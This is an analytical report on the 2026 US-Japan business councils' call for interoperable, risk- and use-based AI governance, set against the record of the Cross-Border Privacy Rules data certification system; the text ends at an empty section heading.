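# The October 2026 call by Japanese and US business councils for interoperable AI governance

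## The two business councils and the terms they use

On 7 October 2026, a Japanese and an American business council asked their governments for AI governance that is interoperable, based on risk and use, and grounded in international standards. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) described the request in those terms the next day. The request was part of a wider statement on trade, investment and technology. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement of the 63rd U.S.-Japan Business Conference* (2026), 130 companies ratified the statement at the final session of the councils' annual conference in Washington. How much the AI request would require of a government depends on how one reads several terms of art in it.

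### Who the councils are

The American body is the U.S.-Japan Business Council (USJBC). It has pressed the interests of US companies in Japan with policymakers in both countries since 1971 and has more than 60 member companies, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S.-Japan Business Council* page. Its chair is David Goeckeler, chief executive of the memory maker Sandisk, and its vice chair is Joseph Bae, co-chief executive of the investment firm KKR.

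Its counterpart is the Japan-U.S. Business Council (JUBC), whose members are large Japanese companies. Makoto Takashima, chairman of Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group, chaired it at the time of the 2026 conference, according to RYT9. A year earlier, the chair was Jun Sawada, chairman of the telecommunications company NTT, The Japan Times reported. The two bodies call themselves "the Councils" when they act together. The similarly named U.S.-Japan Council, a nonprofit that Japanese Americans founded in 2009, is a different organisation.

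USJBC is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the large American business lobby, and the two are hard to separate in practice. The Chamber hosted the 2024 conference in Washington. The council's executive director, Tomoko Hosaka Mullaney (2026), published her account of the meeting that March between President Trump and Prime Minister Takaichi on the Chamber's website. Charles Freeman, the Chamber's senior vice president for Asia, comments publicly on the conferences and travels with the council's delegations. The joint statement nevertheless belongs to the Councils rather than the Chamber, because Japanese companies adopt it on equal terms.

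The number of companies behind the statement has stayed in the same range for four years, and the differences are too small to show growth or decline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) said that the Councils jointly represented 134 companies. The Chamber gave a figure of 136 in its announcement the next year (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024) and more than 120 in its report on the 2025 conference. The 2026 figure of 130 counts the companies that ratified the statement, which may differ from the number of members.

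### How a statement comes about and where it goes

The conference has run for more than 60 years and is older than USJBC. It met in Tokyo in 2023 and 2025 and in Washington in 2024 and 2026, and it is due to return to Tokyo in 2027. The Chamber says more than 250 senior executives attend each year.

USJBC has five working groups: digital economy, energy and infrastructure, financial services, healthcare innovation, and travel, tourism and transportation. The conference follows the same division. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that in 2025 executives first met in plenary sessions, including one on AI and emerging technologies, and then split into five sector sessions to settle on policy priorities. The Councils issued a joint statement for each sector and a general one covering all five. The 2026 statement has the same form, a main text with five annexes. AI spans more than one sector.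 In 2023 it had its own chapter in the main text and also appeared in the recommendations on finance.

The statement is not binding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce described the 2025 text as the "shared recommendations" of the two business communities, and no government signs it or has to respond to it. The companies also take on few obligations. Most of what the Councils "committed to" in 2023 was encouraging or supporting government action. Any effect a statement has must come from its sponsors' considerable access to government.

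Some of the Councils' contact with government happens at the conference. Takeshi Iwaya, then Japan's foreign minister, gave the keynote remarks at the 2025 gala dinner, and a parliamentary vice-minister from the economy ministry took part in the meeting. The Councils then present their statement to both governments. The Japanese government publishes short notes of such visits, so this step is easy to trace in Japan. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) recorded that JUBC representatives called on Prime Minister Takaichi on 8 January 2026. Sawada, by then an adviser to the council, handed her the statement from the previous October and explained the discussion behind it. She replied that the government took its proposals seriously.

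The American council made its own calls on Japanese officials on 25 June 2026. Eight delegates met Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, the government's chief spokesman and coordinator, for about 20 minutes. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), he thanked USJBC for issuing "a valuable statement each year", and they discussed economic security and investment. The delegation also met Toshiyuki Ochi, parliamentary vice-minister at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to METI's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister Ochi Receives Courtesy Call from a Delegation* (2026), they discussed economic relations and what Japanese companies contribute to regional economies in the United States.

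None of the three official notes mentions AI. They are only a few paragraphs long, so this is weak evidence that nobody raised it, but it suggests that AI governance was not the main business of these meetings. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, executives of USJBC companies did speak about US-Japanese collaboration in AI governance at an April 2024 round table with Fumio Kishida, then prime minister.

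The June delegation also gives some idea of which companies speak for the others. Apart from Freeman of the Chamber, its members came from Sandisk, the medical device maker Zimmer Biomet, General Atomics Global, MGM Resorts, Chevron, the IT services company Kyndryl and Citi. None of these seven companies develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Seven companies out of more than 60 are a small sample, but they are a reminder that many of the businesses behind the request buy AI or build it into products, and have to account for it in more than one country.

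### Interoperable, harmonised, recognised

AI governance is the broadest of the terms. It covers the laws, guidelines, standards and company practices, both binding and voluntary, that direct how people build and use AI.

AI governance is interoperable when countries have different rules but the work a company does to comply with one country's rules also counts, wholly or partly, towards complying with another's. Harmonisation means making the rules the same. Mutual recognition is an agreement by which one country legally accepts another's tests or certificates, and countries can make one even if their rules differ.

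Interoperable governance is the loosest of these ideas. A mutual recognition agreement would achieve a strong form of it. A crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, would achieve a weak form, and officials can draw one up without changing any law. Governments can also use international standards, which are specifications that experts from many countries agree on, usually through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. If two governments refer companies to the same standard, a company that follows it has done part of the work each government expects.

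Engineers use "interoperability" differently, to mean the ability of two pieces of software to exchange data and use it. A recruitment program that can read an employer's personnel files is interoperable in that sense. Using a shared file format does not determine whether a regulator in Washington will accept a test that the program's maker ran for a regulator in Tokyo.

The Councils have used "interoperability" and "harmonisation" differently. In their 2023 statement, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in full, they asked both governments to improve "interoperability" in AI governance. For medicines and medical devices, they asked for "harmonization of regulations" so that safe and effective products would be approved promptly. They did not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that both countries already had binding approval procedures for medicines that officials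 could align, while much of their AI governance at that time was voluntary guidance. The Chamber's summary of the 2026 statement again lists "regulatory harmonization" as a headline request separate from cooperation on AI.

### Risk-based and use-based

Risk-based rules set stricter duties where the likely harm is greater. Software that screens job applicants can deprive someone of a livelihood, so a risk-based law would set stricter duties for its maker than for the maker of a spell-checker for job advertisements.

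Use-based rules define an AI system's risk by its purpose rather than by the general abilities of its model. A use-based law would treat screening software and a spelling corrector differently even if both ran on the same language model.

A law can be risk-based or use-based without being both. For example, a law is risk-based but not use-based if it puts extra duties on every developer whose model passes some level of ability, whatever customers later do with the model. The European Union's AI Act mixes the two approaches, with duties for certain uses and further duties for developers of general-purpose models. By asking for governance based on both risk and use, the Councils leaned towards rules that attach to particular applications. Under such rules, a company that builds products on someone else's model would bear most of the duties for a sensitive product itself, but would have few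 or no duties for its many routine uses of AI.

### An invented example: one recruitment tool, two countries

This example uses an invented company and invented rules, not the actual law of Japan or the United States. The company, based in Osaka, sells employers in both countries software that ranks job applicants. Each country requires a technical file describing the software, a written risk assessment, a bias test, and a notice telling applicants that software will rank them. A regulator in each country checks the work and issues a certificate. Both bias tests compare results by sex, but the Japanese test also covers age and the American test also covers race.

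| Arrangement | File and risk assessment | Bias test | Notice to applicants | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | Two of each | Two tests, four comparisons in all | Two | Two |
| Matched frameworks | One of each, with a crosswalk to both sets of rules | One test by sex, age and race | Two | Two |
| Mutual recognition | One of each, under Japanese rules | One test by sex and age | Two | One, valid in both countries |
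| Identical rules | One of each | One test, on whatever comparisons the common rule contains | One text in two languages | Two, unless the countries also recognise each other's |

Under separate rules, the firm produces eight pieces of work, and much of the second set repeats the first under different headings. If the frameworks match, the firm produces only five, because one file, one assessment and one larger test can serve both regulators and only the notices remain separate.

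Matched frameworks reduce the work of showing compliance, but software can still pass one country's bias test and fail the other's. Suppose the software shortlists 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The Japanese rule allows a gap of up to 15 percentage points, so the software passes with a gap of 10. The American rule requires the ratio between the two rates to be at least 0.8. Here the ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75, so the software fails. A crosswalk would correctly match the two requirements as tests for differences by sex, and the firm could use the same applicant data for both, but it would still have to change the product before selling it in the United States.

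Mutual recognition would let the firm sell at once, because in the form the table assumes, the American regulator must accept the Japanese certificate. American applicants would be worse off, since they would face software that fails their own country's test by sex and that nobody has tested by race. A government has to trust the other's rules a good deal before it agrees to that. Under a narrower kind of agreement, a laboratory in Japan tests the software against the American rules, and the American regulator accepts the results. The firm then avoids hiring a second laboratory, but the software must still meet both sets of requirements.

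Identical rules replace the conflicting thresholds of 15 points and 0.8 with a single threshold, but at least one legislature, and perhaps both, must give up its own test. The firm may still need to submit a second application, because two regulators can read the same sentence differently and each may insist on checking the file itself.

The word "interoperable" fits both the crosswalk in the second row of the table and the recognition in the third. A crosswalk would save the Osaka firm paperwork, and officials could publish one on their own authority. Recognition would give the firm a legal right to sell, but it would need an agreement with legal force. Either government could offer either one in response to the Councils' request.

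## What the October 2026 statement asks for

The Councils held their 63rd conference over two days in Washington under the theme "Allied for Growth". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce summarised the 2026 statement as four requests to both governments: speed up investment in each other's economies, expand cooperation on AI and advanced technologies, strengthen resilient and trusted supply chains, and advance regulatory harmonisation and permitting reform. The statement's five annexes correspond to USJBC's five working groups.

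AI governance falls under the second of those requests and had no headline of its own in the Chamber's summary. InfoQuest, the Thai news agency whose report RYT9 carried, led with AI and gave more detail than the Chamber did on what the Councils wanted. The Councils issued their statement in English and Japanese, so InfoQuest's Thai phrases, translated back into English, may differ slightly from the original wording.

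At the press conference, USJBC chair David Goeckeler explained the emphasis on AI. He argued that AI was developing faster than earlier technologies had, so a call for Japan and the United States to step up their discussions and cooperation on it was unavoidable. He also said the relationship between the two countries was about more than immediate advantage, which shifts with circumstances, and he stressed close communication between their businesses. Makoto Takashima, his JUBC counterpart and co-chair of the conference, said a stronger economic partnership would support growth and stability worldwide as well as in the two countries. In RYT9's account, both men argued for more cooperation but did not explain why the Councils preferred one kind of AI rule to another.

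### The AI request, phrase by phrase

Each part of the AI request would give officials a different job.

The Japanese and US governments had already agreed to promote interoperability in AI governance, but the agreement commits them to little. The G7, the group of large advanced democracies to which both belong, adopted an action plan for this during Japan's 2023 presidency. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, the plan allows members' frameworks to differ. It supports interoperable tools for trustworthy AI, workshops and round tables on those tools, and wider participation in writing international standards. It also endorses work with bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. None of these items obliges a regulator to accept a test that a company ran for another country.

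A government could therefore hold a workshop and fairly claim to be promoting interoperability. But to save companies any work, officials have to draw up a crosswalk between the two countries' requirements, identify the duties that have no counterpart, and decide whether evidence prepared for one country is good enough for the other. They also have to do this again whenever either side revises its text. This is harder in the United States because states pass their own AI laws, and a federal agency cannot promise the Japanese government that a state regulator will accept Japanese paperwork.

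To base AI rules on risk and use, a government has to list the uses, sort them by likely harm and attach duties to each group. For instance, a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department might need clinical testing and a doctor's review of each result.

The two countries' lists would also have to match. If Japan treated ranking patients as a high-risk use of AI and the United States treated the same product as a medical device, the supplier would still have to answer different questions from two regulators, even though both systems were based on risk and use.

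The Councils have reasoned similarly about financial products. In the U.S.-Japan Business Council's *Financial Services Joint Statement* from an earlier conference, the two councils' finance groups observed that the line between established financial institutions and new technology companies was blurring. They wanted authorities to judge whether a rule is appropriate by what a product could do to consumers and the financial system. This approach gives less weight to the kind of company selling the product, as a use-based AI rule does to the underlying model.

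Use-based rules suit some AI risks better than others. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes two types. The first is "real social risks", which arise when people use a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms such as safety and human rights. The second centres on anxiety about future artificial general intelligence, systems that could match people across most mental work. A list of uses can address the first type directly, but it is much less obvious what to list for the second. The treatment of frontier models came into dispute later in the autumn.

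Even with ordinary products, the company that sells the hospital its ranking tool may not have built the language model inside it, and may know little about the model's training data or known faults. If the law places most duties on the seller, the seller needs that information from the developer. Governments can require developers to provide it or leave it to contracts. Japan has guidance for such contracts. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* mentions a checklist for contracts between businesses on using and developing AI.

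The Councils called for AI governance grounded in recognised international standards, but RYT9 did not report which standards they had in mind. Industry groups in both countries were more specific in an earlier statement, *Joint Statement 2024 from US-Japan Digital Economy Private Working Group* (2024), published by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. They pointed to standards from ISO and IEC, the two large international standards bodies, and to frameworks such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk management framework (NIST AI RMF). The groups valued these texts for their guidance on data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness, security and reducing bias.

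ISO/IEC standards are international, whereas NIST is an American agency and can revise its AI Risk Management Framework without Japan's consent. If Japan based its guidance on the NIST framework, Japanese companies would find the American market easier to deal with, but the Japanese government would have less control over what its guidance meant. Using an ISO/IEC standard would avoid some of that dependence, but governments would have to wait for experts to agree on it.

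To ground governance in a standard, a government must also give the standard some effect. It can recommend the standard in guidance, require it of companies that sell to public bodies, or write into law that a company following it has met a particular duty. The last option gives companies the most certainty and the standards committee the most power. Even then, a standard may require a company to test for bias without setting a pass mark, so the two regulators in the Osaka example could both adopt it and still disagree about the same software.

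Other business groups had used similar language before the conference. In February 2026, BSA, the software industry's lobby, proposed in *US-Japan* (2026) that the two governments' technology agreement encourage "interoperable risk-based technology governance approaches". Keidanren's 2024 text likewise favoured "flexible and adaptive risk-based" approaches. Neither phrase mentions use, as the Councils' request does. That reference probably narrows the kind of law that would satisfy the Councils more than anything else in their request.

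### The requests that came with it

The Councils presented AI governance as part of a plan for economic growth. According to RYT9, they also wanted the two governments to support joint research and development, develop energy sources to meet the added electricity demand from AI, and make digital infrastructure more secure. They asked for transparent and predictable trade and investment rules so that companies could plan for the long term.

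On 19 March 2026, before the councils made their energy request, the two governments announced a second group of Japanese investments in American power plants. *日米間の戦略的投資に関する共同発表* (2026), a joint announcement on strategic investment from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists small modular reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, at up to $40 billion, and gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas, at up to $17 billion and $16 billion respectively. Data centres on the same sites will take some of the power. Because the plants are in the United States, they do not directly add to the electricity supply of data centres in Japan.

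Technology companies were making the same request elsewhere. At a September meeting of G20 technology ministers, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk both argued for more data centres and the electricity to run them, Japan Today reported in *Zuckerberg, Musk make plea at G20 for more AI data centers*. A government can meet this kind of request by issuing a permit or building a power station. It is harder to tell when a government has met a request for interoperable governance, which may make that request easier to postpone.

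Digital security is closer to AI governance, because companies have asked for much the same measures in both fields. In the 2024 statement that Keidanren published, industry groups asked the two countries to harmonise cybersecurity regulation and standards where possible, using the ISO 27000 series and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They also wanted countries and critical industries to share information about vulnerabilities and threats quickly. A shared approach to security could save part of the compliance work for an AI product that runs on a cloud service, even if the two countries never agreed on a bias test. The U.S.-Japan Business Council's 2025 digital annex had separate headings for trusted AI and cybersecurity.

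The Councils seem to want joint research mainly for growth, but it could also help with governance. Regulators can more readily accept each other's test results if researchers in both countries have worked out together what a test measures and how reliable it is.

The request for predictable trade rules came after Japanese executives objected to new American tariffs at Keidanren's summer forum in July. Eiji Hashimoto, chairman of Nippon Steel, called the tariffs "a major blow to manufacturing", according to News On Japan's *Corporate Japan Sounds Alarm Over Trump Tariffs*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) records that Japan also planned to strengthen its national security reviews of inbound investment. The Councils had asked in 2025 for such screening to be "narrowly tailored", as The Japan Times reported. For a company deciding where to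 build a factory, a new tariff may well matter more than a second AI risk assessment, and officials have to divide their time between the AI request and these trade and investment issues.

### What divergent rules cost

The economic case for interoperability starts with why countries' rules differ. In their earlier U.S.-Japan Business Council statement on financial services, the finance groups argued that regulation fragments because governments have strategic, environmental and technological reasons to act before international best practice has settled. They proposed regular bilateral talks between financial regulators, like those both countries already held with others. Goeckeler's point about speed supports their explanation, since best practice takes longer to catch up with a technology that changes quickly. However, standards and crosswalks can go out of date for the same reason, which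 makes them less effective as a remedy.

Where rules differ, the cost of duplicated work will probably be hardest on small companies, because a risk assessment costs about the same to write however much the product earns.

The Osaka company produced eight pieces of compliance work under separate rules and five under matched frameworks. Suppose each piece costs 5 million yen, even the larger combined bias test. These prices and the large rival in the table are invented.

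| Company | Products | Cost under separate rules | Cost under matched frameworks | Saving as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, sales of 500 million yen | 1 | 40 million yen (8% of sales) | 25 million yen (5%) | 3% |
| Large, sales of 50 billion yen | 1 | 40 million yen (0.08%) | 25 million yen (0.05%) | 0.03% |
| Large, sales of 50 billion yen | 40 | 1.6 billion yen (3.2%) | 1 billion yen (2%) | 1.2% |

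If both companies sell one product, matching the frameworks saves the small one a hundred times more as a share of its sales. If the large company has 40 products and each needs its own file and tests, the difference shrinks to two and a half times, and the large company saves far more money in total. So the argument about small companies is strongest when most of the cost falls once per company, as it does for training staff or setting up a management system, rather than on each product.

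Many small companies would save nothing because they sell only at home. In this example, a Japanese company with no American customers produces four pieces of work at a cost of 20 million yen, with or without a crosswalk. If Japan adopted a common standard that required an additional audit costing 5 million yen, the company would pay a quarter more and gain no new market. Small firms also find it harder to spare an expert for standards meetings. The G7 governments seem to recognize this problem, since Japan's Cabinet Office lists helping small businesses and start-ups participate among the aims of their plan.

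The saving also depends on how much of the work is compulsory. Japan's AI Promotion Act contains only basic principles and a general framework, as CSIS explains, and companies look to the government's AI Guidelines for Business for help managing risk. A company can skip a voluntary assessment that repeats one it has already done, unless a customer or insurer insists on it, but it must comply with each country's binding rules for the same product. For AI in general, much of the benefit may therefore come from preventing future duplication, so today's compliance costs would understate it.

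None of this establishes how large the cost is. Keidanren's 2024 statement with other industry groups calls for common standards but doesn't estimate what divergent AI rules cost the groups' members. A useful estimate would compare companies that sell in one country with similar companies that sell in both, and would separate duplicated work from work that one country's rules would require anyway. Until someone produces those figures for Japan and the United States, the cost argument is stronger for a crosswalk, which is cheap to make, than for a recognition agreement, which requires a government to give up some control over what reaches its market.

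### Whether companies would gain from weak common rules

The companies behind the request would have to obey the rules they want governments to align, so they have an interest in keeping those rules lenient. Common rules could help them do that. Once two governments have agreed on a lenient standard, a government that wants to tighten it must either get the other's agreement or break with the arrangement and face complaints about divergence. Mutual recognition carries a similar risk, because a company can seek its certificate from whichever regulator requires less.

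Business groups have openly favored light regulation. In its passage on international standards, the 2024 statement asked governments to respect "the voluntary efforts of industry", and it supported self-regulation "where appropriate". Months before the Councils met, software companies were also lobbying for interoperable, risk-based governance in a specific agreement between the two governments, as BSA's February 2026 submission shows.

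These companies also have good access to decision-makers. Goeckeler, the chief executive of Sandisk, met Prime Minister Takaichi on 27 August, about six weeks before the conference, along with the head of Sandisk's Japanese partner Kioxia, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Courtesy Call from Mr. Hiroo Ota, President and CEO of Kioxia Corporation* (2026). Few of the people whom an AI system might rank or reject could get such a meeting. Sandisk's *キオクシアとサンディスク、日本で約5兆円を投資しメモリ分野でのリーダーシップを強化* (2026) sets out the two companies' plan to invest about 5 trillion yen in Japan. In it, Goeckeler said he was confident that the investment would become a symbol of successful economic cooperation between Japan and the United States.

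Some of what the Councils ask for happens. In October 2025 they asked for easier visas for experts on business trips, The Japan Times reported, and in March 2026 the White House announced that the United States would prioritise visas for temporary business travellers. This does not prove that the Councils caused the change, because the American government wanted Japanese companies to build factories and had its own reasons to let their engineers in. But the Councils' requests can match what a government is ready to do, so they are worth examining.

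This is evidence of motive and access, but it doesn't show that the Councils asked for weak AI rules, or that business pressure has weakened any particular rule in either country. The companies' interests are also more mixed than the objection implies. A bank or medical device maker that buys a model has good reason to want the developer to document and test it properly, because the buyer will answer to customers and regulators if the product fails. The seven companies in USJBC's June delegation are mostly in this position.

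Common standards can also improve companies' practices. A company that now does nothing about data governance or bias would have to act if a customer or regulator held it to the six matters in the 2024 statement. This is most likely in a country with few binding duties, where a standard adds to what the law requires. In a country with strict duties, the same standard could become a reason to remove them. The Osaka example shows both outcomes, since matched frameworks widened the bias test but mutual recognition left American applicants without the test by race.

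The effect of a common standard would depend on whether it works as a floor or a ceiling. With a floor, a company meets the shared requirements once, but each country can still add its own, so some duplication remains. A ceiling would spare companies more duplication, but it would prevent either country from responding alone when a new harm appears. In finance, the Councils' earlier statement called for a balance between global consistency and suitability to local conditions. Neither RYT9's report nor the Chamber's summary of the 2026 statement indicates what balance they wanted for AI.

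## 2019 to 2022: making data rules work across borders

Business groups in Japan and the United States asked for interoperable data rules four years before the Councils called for interoperable AI governance. Governments already had an interoperable system for certifying companies that move personal data between countries, and they later opened it to the rest of the world. That system's record is the closest thing to a test of what the Councils now want for AI.

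### The 2019 industry statement

On 9 October 2019, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Keidanren and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan (ACCJ) issued the *U.S.-Japan Internet Economy Private Working Group Joint Statement 2019*. To let data cross borders freely, they asked both governments to promote "international interoperability of risk-based security and privacy protection standards across jurisdictions", while respecting each country's own laws on privacy, data protection and intellectual property. They also wanted companies to decide for themselves where to put their servers, and they opposed tariffs on electronic transmissions.

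A year earlier, Keidanren and ACCJ had asked for harmonisation instead of interoperability, under the heading "Harmonization of Personal Data Protection Rules" in their *U.S.-Japan Internet Economy Private Working Group Joint Statement 2018*. One plausible reason for the change is that the United States had no general federal privacy law to harmonise with Japan's, and interoperability required much less action from Congress.

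The 2019 statement had a separate chapter on AI, which did not use the word "interoperability". In that chapter, Keidanren, ACCJ and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked governments to open public data sets and to set human-centred principles for developing and using AI, building on OECD recommendations.

Within a day, Keidanren and ACCJ submitted the statement at a government dialogue on the internet economy, held in Tokyo on 10 and 11 October, according to Japan's communications ministry, MIC (2019). Japan's privacy regulator took part, as did the US State Department, Commerce Department and Federal Communications Commission.

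### Data Free Flow with Trust and the Digital Trade Agreement

The business groups named several ways to make standards interoperable, including "Data Free Flow with Trust" (DFFT), an idea then only a few months old. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had proposed it at the World Economic Forum in January 2019, and the G20 leaders included it in their Osaka declaration that June. As METI explains it, data that is useful to business or society should move freely across borders, provided that people can trust how it is handled with respect to privacy, security and intellectual property.

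DFFT is a goal that does not specify how much protection trust requires, so a government that blocks a transfer and a company that objects can both appeal to it. METI therefore treats company certification as one tool for putting DFFT into practice. It sees a particular need for common rules with emerging economies, some of which have weak or protectionist data protection laws.

In autumn 2019 Japan and the United States also reached a trade deal covering agriculture, industrial goods and the digital economy. In *American Businesses in Japan Applaud Progress on Bilateral Trade Agenda* (2019), ACCJ singled out the digital part, the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement, as the most encouraging.

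### How a company earns a certificate

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) are a voluntary certification system that began in APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific economies. APEC adopted a privacy framework in 2004 and created CBPR in 2011, according to an introduction to the system by JIPDEC, the Japanese body that issues the certificates (*APEC CBPR認証のご紹介*, 2025). Japan joined in 2014, and the first Japanese company earned a certificate in December 2016 (METI, *APEC CBPR（越境プライバシールール）システムの概要*).

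In 2022 Japan, the United States and other participants set up the Global CBPR Forum so that economies outside APEC could take part. The Forum began issuing its own certificates in June 2025. The Forum's system and APEC's run separately, as Inside Global Tech's *Global CBPR and PRP Certifications Launched* (2025) notes, but they still share the same requirements.

A government has to qualify before its companies can. The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* requires the government to have a legal system that fits the common framework and a privacy regulator in the Forum's enforcement network. A government that plans to use the Forum's certifying bodies must also explain how it could enforce the requirements at home.

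To get a certificate, a Japanese company must first come under an accredited privacy organisation, which handles complaints and gives guidance under Japan's privacy law. Okuhara (2024), in *CBPR認証取得の紹介*, describes this as a legal precondition. The company then reviews its own practices against 50 questions, according to METI's *CBPR認証の概要* (2025), a set of slides by the privacy regulator's staff. The questions cover eight of APEC's nine privacy principles. For instance, the company must tell people why it is collecting their data, collect only what it needs, and limit what it passes on.

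Next, an "accountability agent" checks the answers and the company's policies and practices. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agents* lists nine of these bodies, five of them in the United States. Some are private companies, such as TRUSTe and Schellman, while Singapore and South Korea use public agencies. Japan's only agent is a foundation, the Japan Institute for Promotion of Digital Economy and Community (JIPDEC).

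The certificate covers a stated set of data for a limited time. IMDA, Singapore's agent, lists the cloud company BytePlus in its *Directory of Global CBPR certified organisations* as certified from August 2025 to August 2026. The certification covers only customer data that BytePlus collects online when people register accounts and buy cloud services.

If a certified company breaks its promises, a regulator can act under its own national law. For companies that JIPDEC certifies, that regulator is Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can use consumer protection law to pursue a company that publicly promises to follow the requirements and then does not, because the company has misled its customers. *Mapping Updated Global CBPR and Global PRP Systems' Program Requirements* (2026), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership,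 sets out this reasoning. The Centre is a think tank inside the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and is partly funded by more than 85 companies.

### What the certificate replaces in Japanese law

If the Osaka company with the recruitment tool wants to send applicants' files to a contractor in California, Article 28 of Japan's privacy law gives it three ways to do so (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

| Route | What the law requires | Use of a certificate |
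|---|---|---|
| Consent | The applicant agrees after learning the destination country, its privacy system and the recipient's safeguards | None |
| Approved country | The recipient is in the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom | None |
| Safeguards at the recipient | The recipient has a system that meets Japanese standards, shown by a suitable contract or a recognised international certificate | Takes the place of the contract |

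The United States is not an approved country, so the Osaka company must either ask every applicant for consent to the transfer or show that the contractor has adequate safeguards. If the contractor holds a CBPR certificate, the company can send the files without that consent. Until January 2026, Japan's guidelines named only the APEC certificate for this purpose. Baker McKenzie reports that the revised guidelines accept the Global CBPR certificate as well.

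CIPL stresses that domestic law still applies to certified companies wherever it is stricter than the common requirements or differs from them. The Osaka company still has to obey Japanese rules on collecting applicants' data and keeping it secure, and a CBPR certificate does not show that its ranking software treats men and women alike.

In the terms used for AI, this falls between a crosswalk and full mutual recognition. Japan has given the certificate legal effect, but it has not accepted American privacy law as equal to its own. Japan and the European Union did accept each other's laws as equal. In JIPDEC's *CBPR認証の概要* (2024), an official of the privacy regulator explained that the arrangement with Europe is based on assessing countries, whereas CBPR is based on assessing individual companies, whatever the law where they are.

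### Few companies have applied

About 100 companies held Global CBPR certificates when the system opened in June 2025, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026). These certificates covered more than 2,000 entities, since one certificate can extend to a whole corporate group. The number of certified companies grew by 30% in nine months, which would make it about 130, still a small number for a system that APEC created in 2011.

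JIPDEC (2026) listed ten full members and four associates of the Global CBPR Forum as of March 2026. The members include Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The United Kingdom is an associate, and the European Union has not joined. A certificate can do less than the membership list suggests. Only five of the ten members have an accountability agent, and the Forum names only three members (Japan, Singapore and the Dubai International Financial Centre) and one associate (Bermuda) as recognising the Global certificate as a legal basis for transfers.

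In Japan, JIPDEC certified only four companies under CBPR in the year to March 2026, all of them renewals, according to its annual report, *2025年度事業報告書*. They were the payment companies PayPay and Paidy, the internet provider Internet Initiative Japan, and the IT company Intasect Communications. METI had listed the same four in May 2024. By comparison, 17,788 organisations held the Privacy Mark, a domestic certification that JIPDEC also runs. JIPDEC counts the low number of CBPR certificates among the problems it discusses with the government.

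Malcolm Crompton, a consultant whose firm helped to design CBPR, writes in *IIS and CBPR* that participation "has grown only slowly", and attributes this partly to "stout resistance from European interests". Europe's absence surely makes the certificate less valuable to a global company, but it does not explain Japan's figures well. Japanese companies can already send data to Europe without a certificate, and the United States, where a certificate would help them, has been in the system throughout.

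A better explanation for Japan is that a contract serves the same legal purpose as a certificate. The Osaka company can write the safeguards into the agreement it would sign with its contractor anyway, and neither side needs an outside audit. When a Japanese company sends data abroad, the foreign recipient's certificate is usually the one that matters, so the Japanese company may gain little from getting its own. METI's overview shows a case in which the Japanese sender's certificate is enough, but a busy legal department would have to learn about that option too.

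Two of the four certified companies explained their reasons at a government workshop. Neither had been struggling to move data, and both wanted reassurance more than a legal route for transfers. In JIPDEC's *グローバル CBPR の展開・普及に向けて* (2024), a PayPay executive said that the company had no particular difficulty with transfers. Its business was domestic, but it had competitors abroad and wanted an outside check on how it handled personal data. Intasect already had the Privacy Mark, but its risk manager could not tell whether foreign companies and governments would think it sufficient.

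Customers' demands seem to matter a great deal. When JIPDEC asked companies that had newly earned the Privacy Mark why they had applied, about 60% said they wanted to gain the trust of clients and consumers, and 49% said a client had asked whether they had the mark. Only 86 companies replied, about one in ten, so the percentages are rough. Still, they suggest why the domestic mark spread and CBPR did not, because few Japanese clients are likely to ask for a certificate that four companies hold. CIPL argues that CBPR will become more useful as more countries and companies join, which gives governments a reason to persist but gives companies little reason to apply before others do.

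### The case for the system and the case against it

Defenders of CBPR value it for working between countries with very different laws. CIPL points out that a country can take part without a single comprehensive privacy law, as long as some law lets a regulator enforce the requirements. This is why the United States could join. CIPL also rejects the charge that the system is self-regulation, because governments recognise the certificates and regulators back them. The Global CBPR Forum announced that its enforcement network had 29 agencies after Thailand and South Africa joined.

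The main objection is that the common requirements protect people less than the strictest national laws do. CIPL's own comparison with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has evidence for both sides. It found that 72% of the updated CBPR requirements, or about 41 of 57, align fully with the GDPR, and that the GDPR implicitly supports the rest. But this measures how much of CBPR a European regulator could enforce, not how much of the GDPR a certified company has complied with. CIPL also made the comparison in the other direction and found that CBPR does not address data portability, automated decision-making, data protection by design, onward transfers or the GDPR's "legitimate interests" basis for using data.

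The gap most relevant to AI is automated decision-making. When a certified company in California receives a file on someone in Osaka, that person gets the common protections on notice, security and access, but none specific to being ranked by software. CIPL maintains that these gaps need not keep Europe out and could be a starting point for talks, but they are reasonable grounds for a European regulator to refuse to let data leave.

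The Forum has answered part of the criticism by raising its standard. From April 2027 it will have 57 requirements instead of 50, with new duties on sensitive data, children's data, risk assessment and notifying people of breaches. The change should make it easier for countries with strict data rules to trust the certificate. It will also give companies more work, and the Global and APEC requirements will no longer match, even though the system was meant to spare companies duplicate rules.

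### What the Councils asked for in 2021 and 2022

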